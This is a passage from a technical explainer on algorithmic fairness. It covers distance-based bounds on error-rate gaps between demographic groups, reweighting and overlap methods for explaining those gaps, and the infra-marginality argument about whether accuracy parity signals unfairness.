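TV also grows with the number of independent features when the distributions aren't normal. The sum of √(P_0(x) P_1(x)) over all feature values is 1 for identical distributions and smaller for different ones. A standard inequality that Devroye and colleagues cite implies that 1 − TV is at most this sum. For independent features, the joint sum is the product of the separate sums. The sum is about 0.932 for the blood test in the three-cell example, so for 40 independent tests with the same shares it is 0.932 to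 the power of 40, or about 0.06, and TV is at least 0.94.

Calculating the distance only on the features that the classifier uses tightens the bound. This is valid if the groups share a label rule on those features. Dropping features can break that condition, as merging the low and high blood test results did. In the normal example, the condition holds because the other 399 features are irrelevant to the label.

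### Limits that use the pointwise error

If the pointwise error never exceeds some maximum M, the gap is at most M × TV. This follows from a lemma in *To Split or Not to Split* (2020), which studies the effect of using a separate classifier for each group. Subtracting a constant from the pointwise error changes both groups' averages equally, so the analyst can first subtract its lowest value:

|Err_0 − Err_1| ≤ (max e(x) − min e(x)) × TV(P_0, P_1)

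The pointwise errors in the example run from 0.1 to 0.4, so the bound is 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09. Only feature values where the groups' shares differ contribute to the gap, so the middle cell, where the shares are equal, can be left out. This reduces the range to 0.1 and the bound to 0.03, which is the actual gap. Real groups usually differ at least slightly at every feature value, so no values can be left out.

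The range bound requires labels, or some other knowledge of where the classifier does best and worst. Estimating the extremes from many small cells is unreliable because a cell with three people can easily have an observed error rate of 0 or 1 by chance. The estimated range then approaches 1 and the improvement disappears.

A different assumption avoids measuring the range. If the groups share a label rule and the classifier always predicts the more likely label, it is wrong at most half the time at any feature value. The pointwise error then lies between 0 and ½, so

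|Err_0 − Err_1| ≤ ½ × TV(P_0, P_1)

The classifier in the example is optimal in every cell, and the limit on its gap is 0.15. The factor of one half cannot be made smaller without further information, because the optimal classifier's gap is exactly half the total variation distance when labels are fair coin tosses wherever group 0 is more common and certain everywhere else.

Trained models are rarely optimal for every group, but the bound loosens gradually as their error rates rise above the optimum. If a model's error rate in each group is at most 0.05 above the lowest achievable rate, the gap in its error rates between groups is at most ½ × TV + 0.05.

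Some classifiers are designed to sometimes predict the less likely label. A lender that loses more from a default than it earns from a repaid loan may approve only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying. An applicant just below that cutoff is rejected despite an almost 80% chance of repaying, so the pointwise error can approach 0.8, and the bound on the gap in error rates is 0.8 × TV. For a cutoff t on the true probability, the factor is the larger of t and 1 − t.

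When the label rules differ, the range bound still applies to the feature-shift part of the gap. The limit on the whole gap is the distance times the range of one group's pointwise errors, plus the label-rule difference averaged over the other group. Suppose group 1's chance of a positive label in the example's middle cell is 0.7. Group 0's pointwise errors still have a range of 0.3, and the label rules differ by 0.3 in a cell that contains 30% of group 1. The limit is then 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18. The actual gap is 0.12, and the earlier bound, which doesn't multiply the distance by the range, gives 0.39.

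### Other distances between distributions

These bounds all multiply the total variation distance by a smaller number, while another approach replaces the distance. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, study distances found by averaging each function in a chosen class under two distributions and taking the largest difference between the two averages. The class of all functions with values between 0 and 1 gives the total variation distance, and a smaller class gives a smaller distance. Their definition of total variation uses functions between −1 and 1, which doubles it.

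If the groups share a label rule, the error gap is the difference between the groups' averages of e(x). Any such distance therefore limits the gap if its class contains the pointwise error, perhaps after rescaling:

|Err_0 − Err_1| ≤ C × D(P_0, P_1)

*Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) assumes that the loss function satisfies an inequality of this form and uses it to limit differences between groups. The practical difficulty is the constant C, which depends on the pointwise error e. For the total variation distance, C is the range of e, which never exceeds 1, but it can be large or infinite for other distances.

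A large constant can make the bound loose even when the distance is small. In Chi and colleagues' bound on mean squared error, for example, the total variation distance between the groups' outcome distributions is multiplied by 8M² when outcomes and predictions lie between −M and M. Squared error cannot exceed 4M², so the bound is uninformative once that distance reaches 0.5.

Bounds based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the Hellinger distance are never tighter than the total variation bound, because they are upper bounds on total variation itself. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most the square root of half this divergence. In the three-cell example, this limits the gap to 0.37. The Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities,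 limits it to 0.36, and total variation limits it to 0.30. The first two measures can be convenient for fitted density models, where a formula may exist for them but not for total variation.

### Scores and the Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart the groups' values are. If we pair members of group 0 with members of group 1, the total variation distance is the smallest possible share of pairs whose values differ at all, while the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible average difference within pairs. If everyone in group 0 has a score of 0.30 and everyone in group 1 has a score of 0.32, the total variation distance is 1 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.02.

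Sriperumbudur and colleagues define the Wasserstein distance using the class of functions whose values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between those points. The pointwise error belongs to this class if, for example, the classifier predicts 1 when a score s is at least 0.5, and s is calibrated in both groups, meaning that a share s of the people with that score have a positive label. The pointwise error is then min(s, 1 − s). Moving the score by 0.02 changes this error by at most 0.02, so the gap in error rates is at most the Wasserstein distance between the groups' score distributions.

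For a single number such as a score, the distance is the area between the two cumulative distributions. In the three-cell example, the scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. Between 0.1 and 0.4, the cumulative shares are 0.5 in group 0 and 0.2 in group 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 they are 0.8 and 0.5. The gap is 0.3 in both intervals, so the area is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.21. This is tighter than the plain bound of 0.30 but looser than half the total variation distance, which is 0.15.

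With scores of 0.30 and 0.32, the Wasserstein bound is now the tighter one. The classifier predicts 0 for everyone, so the error rates are 0.30 and 0.32, and the gap of 0.02 equals the Wasserstein distance. Half the total variation distance would allow a gap of 0.5.

This bound cannot fall below the difference in base rates, which is 0.21 in the three-cell example, because a calibrated score averages to the group's base rate and the Wasserstein distance is at least the difference between the averages. The bound also depends on the cutoff being 0.5. If everyone in one group scores 0.30, everyone in the other scores 0.32, and the cutoff is 0.31, the classifier predicts 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. The error rates are then 0.30 and 0.68, and the gap of 0.38 is 19 times the Wasserstein distance of 0.02.

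An analyst who has both score distributions and trusts the calibration can compute the two error rates without a bound by averaging min(s, 1 − s) over each group, which gives 0.21 and 0.24 in the example. The bound is more useful for working out how much the error rates could change in the future. If each group's score distribution moves by at most 0.01 in Wasserstein distance and the score remains calibrated, each error rate changes by at most 0.01 and the gap by at most 0.02.

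Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, calculate the worst value a fairness measure can take when the population changes by a limited Wasserstein distance. They measure that change in the features rather than in a calibrated score. This raises a further problem, because a small change in a feature near the decision boundary can flip a yes-or-no decision. Suppose everyone has label 0, the classifier predicts 1 when a feature is at least 0.5, and everyone in one group has the value 0.49 while everyone in the other has 0.51. The Wasserstein distance between the groups is only 0.02, but the gap in their false positive rates is 1. To get quantitative bounds, Ehyaei and colleagues assume that the model's score changes at some minimum rate near the boundary and that people aren't too concentrated around it.

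A short calculation shows how such a condition helps. Pair the groups so that the average distance within pairs is W, and suppose that at most a share Bδ of group 0 lies within any distance δ of the boundary. Two paired people can receive different predictions only if they are at least δ apart, which is true of at most a share W/δ of pairs, or if the member of group 0 is within δ of the boundary. Choosing the best δ limits the share of such pairs to 2√(BW). If the shared label rule changes by at most L per unit of distance, pairs with the same prediction add at most LW, so

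|Err_0 − Err_1| ≤ LW + 2√(BW)

With B and L equal to 1, a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.21, and a distance of 0.0001 gives 0.02. Because of the square root, the groups must be very close before the limit becomes small. Unlike total variation, the Wasserstein distance also depends on how the analyst measures distance between people, for example on how many years of age count as much as one year of education.

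### Distances restricted to possible error sets

The event that attains the total variation distance may not be a set of mistakes the classifier could make. If the features determine the label, the classifier's mistakes are the cases where it disagrees with the true rule. When both rules come from a known class, the analyst can tighten the bound by maximizing the difference in probability between groups only over sets where two rules in that class disagree, as Ben-David and colleagues did in domain adaptation.

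Suppose a test has ten ordered results, and a person's label is 1 if their result is above some threshold. A classifier that uses a different threshold errs only on the results between the two thresholds, which form an unbroken interval. Now suppose group 0 has 15% of its members at each odd-numbered result and 5% at each even-numbered one, and group 1 has the reverse. The total variation distance between the groups is 0.50, attained by the event that the result is odd. But in any interval, the numbers of odd and even results differ by at most one, so the groups' shares in that interval, and therefore their error rates, differ by at most 0.10.

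The argument extends to uncertain labels if the chance of a positive label rises with the test result and the classifier predicts 1 above a threshold. The chance of error at a given test result then rises up to the threshold and falls after it, so for any level u, the results with a chance of error above u form an interval. The gap between the groups' error rates is the average over u of the differences between the groups' shares in these intervals, so the limit of 0.10 still holds.

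Restricting the sets doesn't always tighten the bound. In the three-cell example, the low results alone form an interval and attain the full distance of 0.30. With 400 independent normal features, the set that attains the distance of 0.95 is everyone whose features sum to more than a certain value. A linear classifier could err on exactly that set, so knowing that all the rules are linear does not lower the bound.

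Knowing that the rules use few features tightens the bound in this example. If the label depends on one of the 400 features and the classifier on another, the pointwise error depends on at most two. The total variation distance between the groups on any two features is 0.11, so the gap in error rates cannot exceed 0.11, even if the analyst doesn't know which two features the rules use.

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, restrict the sets to subgroups defined by a combination of attribute values, such as women over 60. Their distance is the largest difference between two distributions in the share of any such subgroup. It is never larger than the total variation distance, and it identifies the subgroup with the largest difference. They designed it for tasks such as comparing training data with a census, but it can also compare the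 features of two demographic groups.

Each leaf of a decision tree is a subgroup of this kind. If the groups share a label rule within every leaf, the gap for a tree with k leaves is at most k/2 times the maximum subgroup discrepancy. With eight leaves and a maximum discrepancy of 0.02, the limit is 0.08. With hundreds of leaves, the limit is likely to exceed the plain bound.

The restricted distance also has a true upper confidence limit, which the total variation distance lacks in general. By Němeček and colleagues' theorem, a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires about 78,000 people per group with ten yes-or-no features and about 270,000 with forty. Counting the people in each cell would be infeasible with forty such features, because they define more than a trillion cells.

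### Kernel distances

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two people's features are, and each kernel defines a class of functions together with a measure of their size, called a norm. Functions that change sharply between similar people have a large norm. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between two groups' averages of any function with a norm of at most 1. If the pointwise error has norm B, then

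|Err_0 − Err_1| ≤ B × MMD(P_0, P_1)

The simplest kernel for the three-cell example is 1 for two people in the same cell and 0 otherwise. The norm of e is then the square root of 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.2², or 0.46. The MMD is the square root of 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.42, and the limit is their product, 0.19. Subtracting the average of the three pointwise errors from each one leaves the gap unchanged but lowers the norm to 0.22, which reduces the limit to 0.09.

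With continuous features, researchers often use a Gaussian kernel, which decreases smoothly as two people become less similar. Every function in the kernel's class is continuous, but the pointwise error of a yes-or-no classifier usually jumps at the decision boundary. When it does, the error has no finite norm in that class, so the bound does not limit the error gap, however small the MMD is.

For calibrated scores, the kernel min(s, s′), the smaller of two people's scores, does work. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) uses it to study how closely a score can satisfy several fairness criteria. With a cutoff of 0.5, the pointwise error min(s, 1 − s) has a norm of 1 under this kernel, so the gap is at most the MMD. This limit is 0.25 in the three-cell example and 0.14 for scores of 0.30 and 0.32. The Wasserstein distance gives limits of 0.21 and 0.02, and it never exceeds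 the MMD under this kernel.

Kernel distances are more useful when the quantity of interest is smooth. In *FairSplit*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) train a representation and bound how much a linear model's average outputs can differ between groups. The bound depends on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of how strongly the representation depends on the group. With two equally large groups, two output classes, 64 dimensions and weights no larger than 1, the difference is at most 32 × √HSIC. These outputs are the numbers the model calculates before it chooses a class, so the theorem does not bound the difference in selection rates or the error gap.

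### What a finite list of fairness criteria can establish

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that checking a finite list of fairness criteria or classifiers cannot establish that two groups have the same distribution when the features take infinitely many values. A bound on every classifier's gap is therefore still useful after an evaluator has checked many criteria or classifiers and found no difference between the groups.

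Many fairness criteria require two groups to have the same average of some test function. For equal selection rates, the function is 1 for people the classifier selects and 0 for others. With a suitable kernel, Matsui Smola and Smola represent each test function as a vector v and the difference between the groups as a vector δ, which is zero only if the groups' distributions are identical. The difference in averages is the dot product of v and δ, so a criterion is satisfied when v is at right angles to δ.

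Suppose the groups differ but satisfy every criterion on a list. Then δ is at right angles to all of those criteria. The groups violate the criterion given by the unit vector in the direction of δ, and the size of the violation is the MMD. Adding that criterion to the list does not solve the problem in general, because for any longer list, some pair of groups satisfies every criterion and still differs.

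To prove that such groups exist, we can divide the possible feature values into m + 2 regions and adjust one group's share in each. Satisfying m criteria and keeping the total probability at 1 imposes m + 1 conditions, so at least one adjustment remains free. If the features take only a few values, a few criteria can leave no adjustment free. In the three-cell example, the groups satisfy one criterion, equal shares in the middle cell, but still differ. Adding a second criterion, equal shares in the first cell, would guarantee identical distributions.

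Under a shared label rule, accuracy parity for one classifier is also a criterion of this kind, where the test function is the classifier's error at each point. Finding no gap for ten classifiers therefore does not necessarily limit the gap for an eleventh. The formula for the largest possible gap leads to the same conclusion without kernels. If the groups' feature distributions differ anywhere that the label is more predictable than a coin toss, some classifier has different error rates across the groups.

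Matsui Smola and Smola's results show that a finite list can cover a limited class of criteria completely, although they write that such a list "certifies nothing". For example, if the groups have equal averages of d features, they also have equal averages of every linear combination of those features. A well-chosen list also limits the MMD. Once the best m criteria hold, the MMD is at most 2√λ, where λ is the variance of the pooled data along the next most variable direction in the kernel's space.

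On real data, a few criteria sometimes captured most of the difference. The researchers checked the directions of greatest variance first and measured how much of the squared MMD remained. Reducing the remainder to 10% took 12 criteria for men and women in Adult, two for Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and 30 for white and non-white people in Californian income data. Separately, they matched the groups so that every feature had exactly the same average in both. A test based on the Gaussian kernel still detected a difference between the groups in all three datasets.

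The paper calls the remaining MMD "residual unfairness", which is misleading if read literally. MMD measures any difference in the feature distributions, including differences that don't affect a classifier's errors, like those in the 399 irrelevant features. The paper acknowledges that how much a difference matters depends on the application. It also applies the same framework to learned features that hide group membership.

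### Choosing a bound

Bounds are most useful for classifiers that nobody has tested yet and for populations that may change. When several bounds apply, the analyst can use the smallest. The values in the table are for the original three-cell example, where the gap is 0.03.

| Bound | Value | What it requires | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV of the features | 0.30 | Shared label rule | Any group-blind classifier, with few features |
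| TV of the features the classifier uses | 0.30 | Shared label rule on those features | Many irrelevant features |
| TV of features and labels jointly | 0.30 | Labels from both groups | Label rules that may differ |
| TV reduced for uncertain labels | 0.21 | Known, shared label rule | The worst case over all classifiers |
| Half of TV | 0.15 | Shared label rule, and a classifier that predicts the more likely label | A well-trained classifier and few labels |
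| TV × range of pointwise error | 0.09 | Shared label rule, and the highest and lowest pointwise error | A classifier whose error rate is similar everywhere |
| Wasserstein distance between scores | 0.21 | Score calibrated in both groups, with a cutoff of 0.5 | Slightly displaced scores, or limits on future change |
| Distance restricted to intervals | 0.30 | Chance of a positive label that rises with one feature, and a threshold classifier | Groups that differ in a pattern no threshold rule can follow |
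| Norm × MMD, same-cell kernel | 0.09 | Shared label rule, and a pointwise error with a known, finite norm | Functions that vary smoothly over many features, with a smoother kernel |
| Error Decomposition Theorem | 0.75 | Each group's noise and optimal decisions | Nearly noiseless labels |

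## Testing whether feature shift explains a gap, and whether the gap is unfair

The total variation distance only limits how much feature shift can contribute to an error gap. An evaluator who has true labels for both groups can estimate the actual contribution, usually by weighting the members of one group so that their features match the other group's and then recomputing their error rate. If the groups share a label rule, the recomputed rate equals the other group's rate, so any remaining difference comes from a difference in label rules.

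### Reweighting one group to match the other

Matching group 0 to group 1 takes four steps:

1. Give each member of group 0 the weight P_1(x)/P_0(x), where x is that person's features. People whose features are more common in group 1 get a weight above 1.
2. Add up the weights of the people the classifier got wrong and divide by the group's total weight. This is the error rate group 0 would have with group 1's features.
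3. Subtract group 0's ordinary error rate from the reweighted rate. The result is feature shift's contribution to the gap.
4. Subtract the reweighted rate from group 1's error rate. The result is the contribution of different label rules.

The table applies the first two steps to 1,000 members of group 0 in the original three-cell example.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
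| Members of group 0 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 50 | 120 | 40 | 210 |
| Weight per person | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | |
| Weighted members | 200 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Weighted errors | 20 | 120 | 100 | 240 |

The reweighted error rate is 0.24, the same as group 1's. Feature shift therefore accounts for the whole gap of 0.24 − 0.21 = 0.03, and the label rules contribute nothing.

Now suppose group 1's chance of a positive label in the middle cell is 0.7 instead of 0.4, so its error rate is 0.33. Group 0 is unchanged, and its reweighted error rate is still 0.24. Feature shift again contributes 0.03 and the label rules contribute the other 0.09, the same split the exact identity gave.

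With more than a few features, evaluators can't count people in cells, so they calculate the weights from a group predictor. If the predictor gives someone a probability π of belonging to group 1, and the two samples are equally large, that person's weight is π/(1 − π). In the third cell π is 5/7, which gives the weight of 2.5. The predictor has to give accurate probabilities, not just guess the right group. If it misses part of the feature shift, the weights won't correct for that part, and evaluators will wrongly attribute its effect to the label rules.

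Weighting also reduces precision. The 1,000 weighted people in the table give an estimate about as precise as 613 equally weighted people would. With 200 people from group 1, a 95% interval for the label-rule contribution of 0.09 runs from about 0.02 to 0.16.

### Comparing groups only where they overlap

When the groups differ greatly, some weights become extreme. A person whose feature value is 100 times as common in group 1 as in group 0 gets a weight of 100, so a handful of people can determine the estimate. The table shows this effect for one normally distributed feature with the same standard deviation in both groups. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision.

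| Difference in means, in standard deviations | Total variation distance | Effective size of a sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 779 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 368 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.95 | Less than 1 |

In the last row, it would take about nine million members of group 0 to match the precision of one equally weighted person. The estimate may not look this imprecise in practice, because a sample of 1,000 probably contains none of the rare people with the largest weights. At a distance of 1, no member of group 0 has features found in group 1, so there is no one to weight, and the data cannot show how often the classifier would err on a member of group 0 who had those features.

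Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid extreme weights by comparing two populations only where they overlap. They wanted to explain why a model does worse on a new population than on its training population, but the method works equally well for two demographic groups. It moves both groups to a shared distribution, proportional to

P_0(x) P_1(x) / [P_0(x) + P_1(x)]

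which is large only where both groups have many members. With equally large samples, each member of group 0 gets the weight π and each member of group 1 gets 1 − π. No weight can exceed 1. People whose features make their group obvious get almost none.

In the three-cell example, the shared distribution puts about 33%, 34% and 33% of people in the three cells. The method then goes from one group's error rate to the other's in three steps.

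| | Shared label rule | Group 1's label rule is 0.7 in the middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0's error on its own features | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Group 0's error on the shared distribution | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Group 1's error on the shared distribution | 0.236 | 0.339 |
| Group 1's error on its own features | 0.240 | 0.330 |

The change from the second row to the third comes from the label rules, since only the group differs between those rows. It is 0 with the shared label rule and 0.103 with the changed one. The other two changes come from feature shift.

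Full reweighting attributed 0.09 of the gap to the label rules, compared with 0.103 using the shared distribution. The figures differ because the middle cell, where the label rules differ, contains 30% of each group but 34% of the shared distribution. Cai and colleagues also consider a shared distribution proportional to the smaller of P_0(x) and P_1(x). It puts 43% of people in the middle cell, so the label rules contribute 0.129 and feature shift slightly reduces the gap. In their experiments, the choice of shared distribution made little qualitative difference. If the groups share a label rule, its contribution is zero under every choice, so evaluators can put more trust in whether the contribution is zero than in an exact percentage.

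Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts employment from census data. They trained the model on people in West Virginia, where it was right 70% of the time, and applied it to people in Maryland, where it was right 61% of the time. They had deliberately left education out of the features. Marylanders tend to have more education, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of being employed in the two states. The method correctly attributed much of the drop in accuracy to this difference in label rules. When the researchers added education to the features and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

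The overlap method describes only the people in the overlap. If two groups have a total variation distance of 0.95, the average overlap weight is below 0.05. The comparison then depends mostly on a few unusual members of each group, and the classifier may treat typical members quite differently.

### When features, labels or scores account for a gap

An evaluator can match groups on their features, their true labels, or the scores a model gives them. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) work out which kind of matching removes the difference between groups under various assumptions about how the data arose.

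They distinguish cases where the features influence the label, as smoking influences heart disease, from cases where the label influences the features, as a disease produces shadows on an X-ray. In either case, the groups can differ in two basic ways, or in both at once.

| Case | What differs between the groups | What accounts for a group-blind classifier's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Features, with a shared label rule | Features |
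| Outcome shift | The label rule, with the same feature distribution | None of the three |
| Label shift | Base rates, though people with the same label have the same distribution of features | Labels |
| Presentation shift | Features among people with the same label, with equal base rates | None of the three |
| Complex shift | Both of the differences for one causal direction | None of the three |

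Label shift is easy to mistake for covariate shift because the feature distributions differ in both. Suppose a disease looks the same on a scan in either group but affects 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. The total error rates could then be 0.18 and 0.12, as in the earlier example of equalised odds. If the evaluator reweights the second group so that 40% of its members have the disease, that group's error rate also becomes 0.18. Matching the groups on their scans would not generally close the gap, because someone with an ambiguous scan is more likely to be ill if they belong to the first group. This difference in the label rules also means that the plain total variation bound doesn't apply.

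Scores account for the gap if they are calibrated in both groups. People with the same score then have the same chance of a positive label and get the same prediction, so the classifier errs equally often on both groups at every score. A well-fitted group-blind model is calibrated in both groups under covariate shift, but in the other cases a model generally needs the sensitive attribute as an input. In the three-cell example with the changed label rule and equally large groups, a group-blind model would give everyone in the middle cell a score of 0.55, which is too high for group 0 and too low for group 1.

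Pfohl and colleagues use a third comparison. They weight the whole population, including the group in question, to match that group's features, then subtract the resulting error from the group's own. Each person's weight is the probability that someone with their features belongs to the group, so weights stay between 0 and 1. If the difference is not zero, the features don't fully account for the group's performance.

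The size of this difference depends on the group's share of the population, because the group is part of the population it is compared with. With the changed label rule and equally large groups, the difference is 0.045 for group 1, half of the 0.09 that full reweighting gives. If group 1 makes up only 20% of the population, the difference is 0.072 for group 1 and −0.018 for group 0. A value near zero for a large majority group is therefore weak evidence that the groups share a label rule.

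### Simulations and census data

Pfohl and colleagues checked their predictions on synthetic data, where they knew the true causal structure. For each case they simulated data for 70,000 people, trained a model on 50,000 and tested it on the other 20,000. Their main measure was log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened. They repeated the analysis for several other measures, including false positive and false negative rates. The results generally agreed with the theory. Matching on features removed the differences for group-blind models under covariate shift, and matching on labels did so under label shift.

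Matching on features also removed the gaps in one simulation where the label rules differed. A higher value of the single feature made a positive label more likely in one group and less likely in the other. But the groups' means were four standard deviations apart, which is a total variation distance of 0.95. Almost everyone with features typical of a group belonged to it, so a population weighted to match the group consisted almost entirely of its own members, and the test came close to comparing the group with itself.

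This test can detect little at such distances. For equally large groups, Pfohl and colleagues' difference equals the average overlap weight times the label-rule contribution on Cai and colleagues' shared distribution. In the three-cell example, that is 0.436 × 0.103 = 0.045. At a total variation distance of 0.95, the average weight is below 0.05, so the difference in error rates stays below 0.05 even if the two groups have opposite label rules. For data such as chest X-rays, which can reveal a patient's race almost perfectly, the test will therefore almost always indicate that features explain the gap.

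The researchers then used census records from California, divided into six groups by race and ethnicity. One model predicted whether each of about 950,000 working adults earned more than $50,000 a year. The share who did ranged from 20% of Hispanic people to 50% of white people. A second model predicted whether each of about 730,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. The share who had it ranged from 29% of Asian people to 51% of Black people.

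The features generally did not account for the differences in performance on public insurance, but they accounted for more of the differences on income. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved insurance predictions for nearly every group but improved income predictions only slightly. A total variation bound that assumes a shared label rule is therefore easier to defend for the income model than for the insurance model, though that assumption may not hold exactly for either. The group-blind income model was still miscalibrated for people in the "Other" category, who made up less than 1% of the data.

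### What a successful match leaves open

Even if matching on features removes a gap, a better classifier might still reduce it. In the original three-cell example, a classifier that predicts 0 for everyone has error rates of 0.33 in group 0 and 0.54 in group 1. Reweighting group 0 to match group 1's features raises its error rate to exactly 0.54, so feature shift accounts for the entire gap of 0.21. But the classifier that predicts 1 in the third cell has a gap of only 0.03 and makes fewer mistakes in both groups.

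Pfohl and colleagues themselves point out that under covariate shift, any group-blind model passes the test, however badly it fits. The test therefore can't distinguish errors caused by a bad fit from errors no model could avoid. A model might do poorly on one group because the training data contained few people like its members, and matching on features would hide this. Evaluators can help catch such cases by also comparing each group's error with the lowest error anyone has achieved using the same features.

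Matching on scores has a similar weakness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that estimates risk from postcode alone. If Black and white applicants in each postcode default at the same rate, the bank's scores are calibrated for both groups. But because the bank ignores income and credit history, it could still turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk postcodes.

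The data may also misrepresent the population. Suppose the groups share the same label rule in the population, but members of group 1 with positive labels are only half as likely as everyone else to enter the dataset. In the middle cell, their recorded chance of a positive label is then 0.25 instead of 0.4, and the test finds a difference in label rules that doesn't exist in the population. Selection can also hide a real difference. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to state how people entered the dataset before interpreting either result.

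### Finding the subgroups behind a difference

An average over everyone can miss differences that cancel. Suppose group 1's chance of a positive label is 0.7 in the middle cell and 0.98 in the third, while group 0's is 0.4 and 0.8. The classifier errs more often on group 1 than on group 0 in the middle cell and less often in the third. Group 1's total error is 0.24, the same as group 0's after reweighting. The test therefore shows no effect of the label rules, even though the groups' label rules differ in two of the three cells.

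A classifier can have a lower total error rate on one group even if it does worse on that group in both easy and hard cases. For example, it might err on 10% of group 0 and 12% of group 1 in easy cases, and on 40% and 45% in hard ones. If 80% of group 0's cases are hard but only 20% of group 1's are, the total error rates are 34% for group 0 and about 19% for group 1. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) study such reversals for models that return a set of possible labels instead of a single prediction. They compare the average size of these sets within categories such as occupation, and use overlap weights to see how much of the overall difference comes from the mix of people in each group.

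*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that searches for the affected subgroups directly. SHIFT compares a model's performance in two settings, such as two hospitals, and the settings could also be two demographic groups. The user first chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss of performance that would matter. One test then checks whether feature shift causes a loss of at least that size in any large enough subgroup, and another checks whether a difference in the label rules does. In the cancelling example, the second test could pick out the middle cell, where the classifier errs on 70% of group 1 and 40% of group 0.

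If either test finds such a subgroup, SHIFT searches for an explanation that involves only a few variables. For each candidate set of variables, it tests whether a change in those variables alone would reproduce the loss of performance in every subgroup, and it keeps the sets that the data don't rule out. A small sample may rule out very few, so Singh and colleagues leave it to a human expert to decide which of the remaining candidates are real causes.

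*ShapShift* (2026) attributes a change in a model's predictions to particular subgroups using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. Because it explains predictions rather than mistakes, it is better suited to a difference in selection rates than to an error gap.

### The argument from risk distributions

Even a complete explanation of a gap does not settle whether the gap is unfair. In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Many readers took this as proof of bias. A 2019 Idaho bill sought to require pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups, but that requirement never became law.

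Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that such differences are a poor sign of unfairness. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) develop the argument in an expanded version of the same paper, starting with what is best for one person. If early treatment of diabetes is worth 50 times the cost of a blood test, a patient should have the test if their risk is at least 2%. A doctor who applies that cutoff to everyone makes the best available decision for each patient and holds everyone to the same standard.

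A group's error rates depend on both the standard and how many of its members lie far above or below the cutoff, which varies with the group's distribution of risk. The average risk in a group is its base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different risk distributions, whichever features the model uses. Economists call the effect of these distributions on error rates the problem of infra-marginality, because error rates depend on people away from the margin where the decision changes.

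Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate the problem with health survey data on about 15,000 American adults. In the data, diabetes affects 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans. With a risk cutoff of 1.5%, doctors would screen 81% of Asian and 69% of white patients, and the false positive rates would be 79% and 67%. Screening 75% of each group would require cutoffs of 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients at relatively high risk would then miss a test they should have, and some white patients would get one they don't need.

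Their theorem covers selection rates and false positive rates, but the point also applies to total error. If recommending a test counts as predicting diabetes, the diabetes figures imply total errors of about 71% for Asian patients and 62% for white patients. Almost all of these errors are unnecessary blood tests, which total error weights the same as missed cases of diabetes. The nine-point gap is therefore very weak evidence about which group the policy serves better.

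Requiring equal error rates can also favour worse predictions. In the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel's model ranked Black defendants by risk about as well as white defendants, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75, but had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants. They then deliberately made the model worse by replacing the scores of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants with averages. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance, so which Black defendants the model would detain had little to do with their risk.

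The argument justifies a single cutoff only if the risk estimates are accurate, and a group-blind classifier's estimates can be inaccurate because it leaves out the sensitive attribute. Asian patients have a higher rate of diabetes than white patients of the same age and body mass index, so a model that ignores race underestimates Asian patients' risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculate that a nominal cutoff of 1.5% on such a model's estimates amounts to an actual risk cutoff of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. The argument therefore justifies differences that come from the distribution of risk, but not those that come from applying one score to groups with different label rules.

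### The case for accuracy parity

Defenders of accuracy parity start from the harm that errors do to people. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) cites work by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova on how unequal error rates in predicting reoffending can lead to harsher penalties for one group. Jail harms a defendant who would not have reoffended just as much whether the error came from biased data or from an unusual distribution of risk. If one group contains more of these wrongly jailed defendants, it bears more of the harm from a system that is supposed to serve everyone.

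This reply is strongest when base rates are equal. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan. The lender has good information about the first group, and estimates a 10% chance of repayment for half of its applicants and a 90% chance for the other half. The lender has poor information about the second group, and estimates a 40% chance for half and a 60% chance for the other half. The estimates are all calibrated, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 50%.

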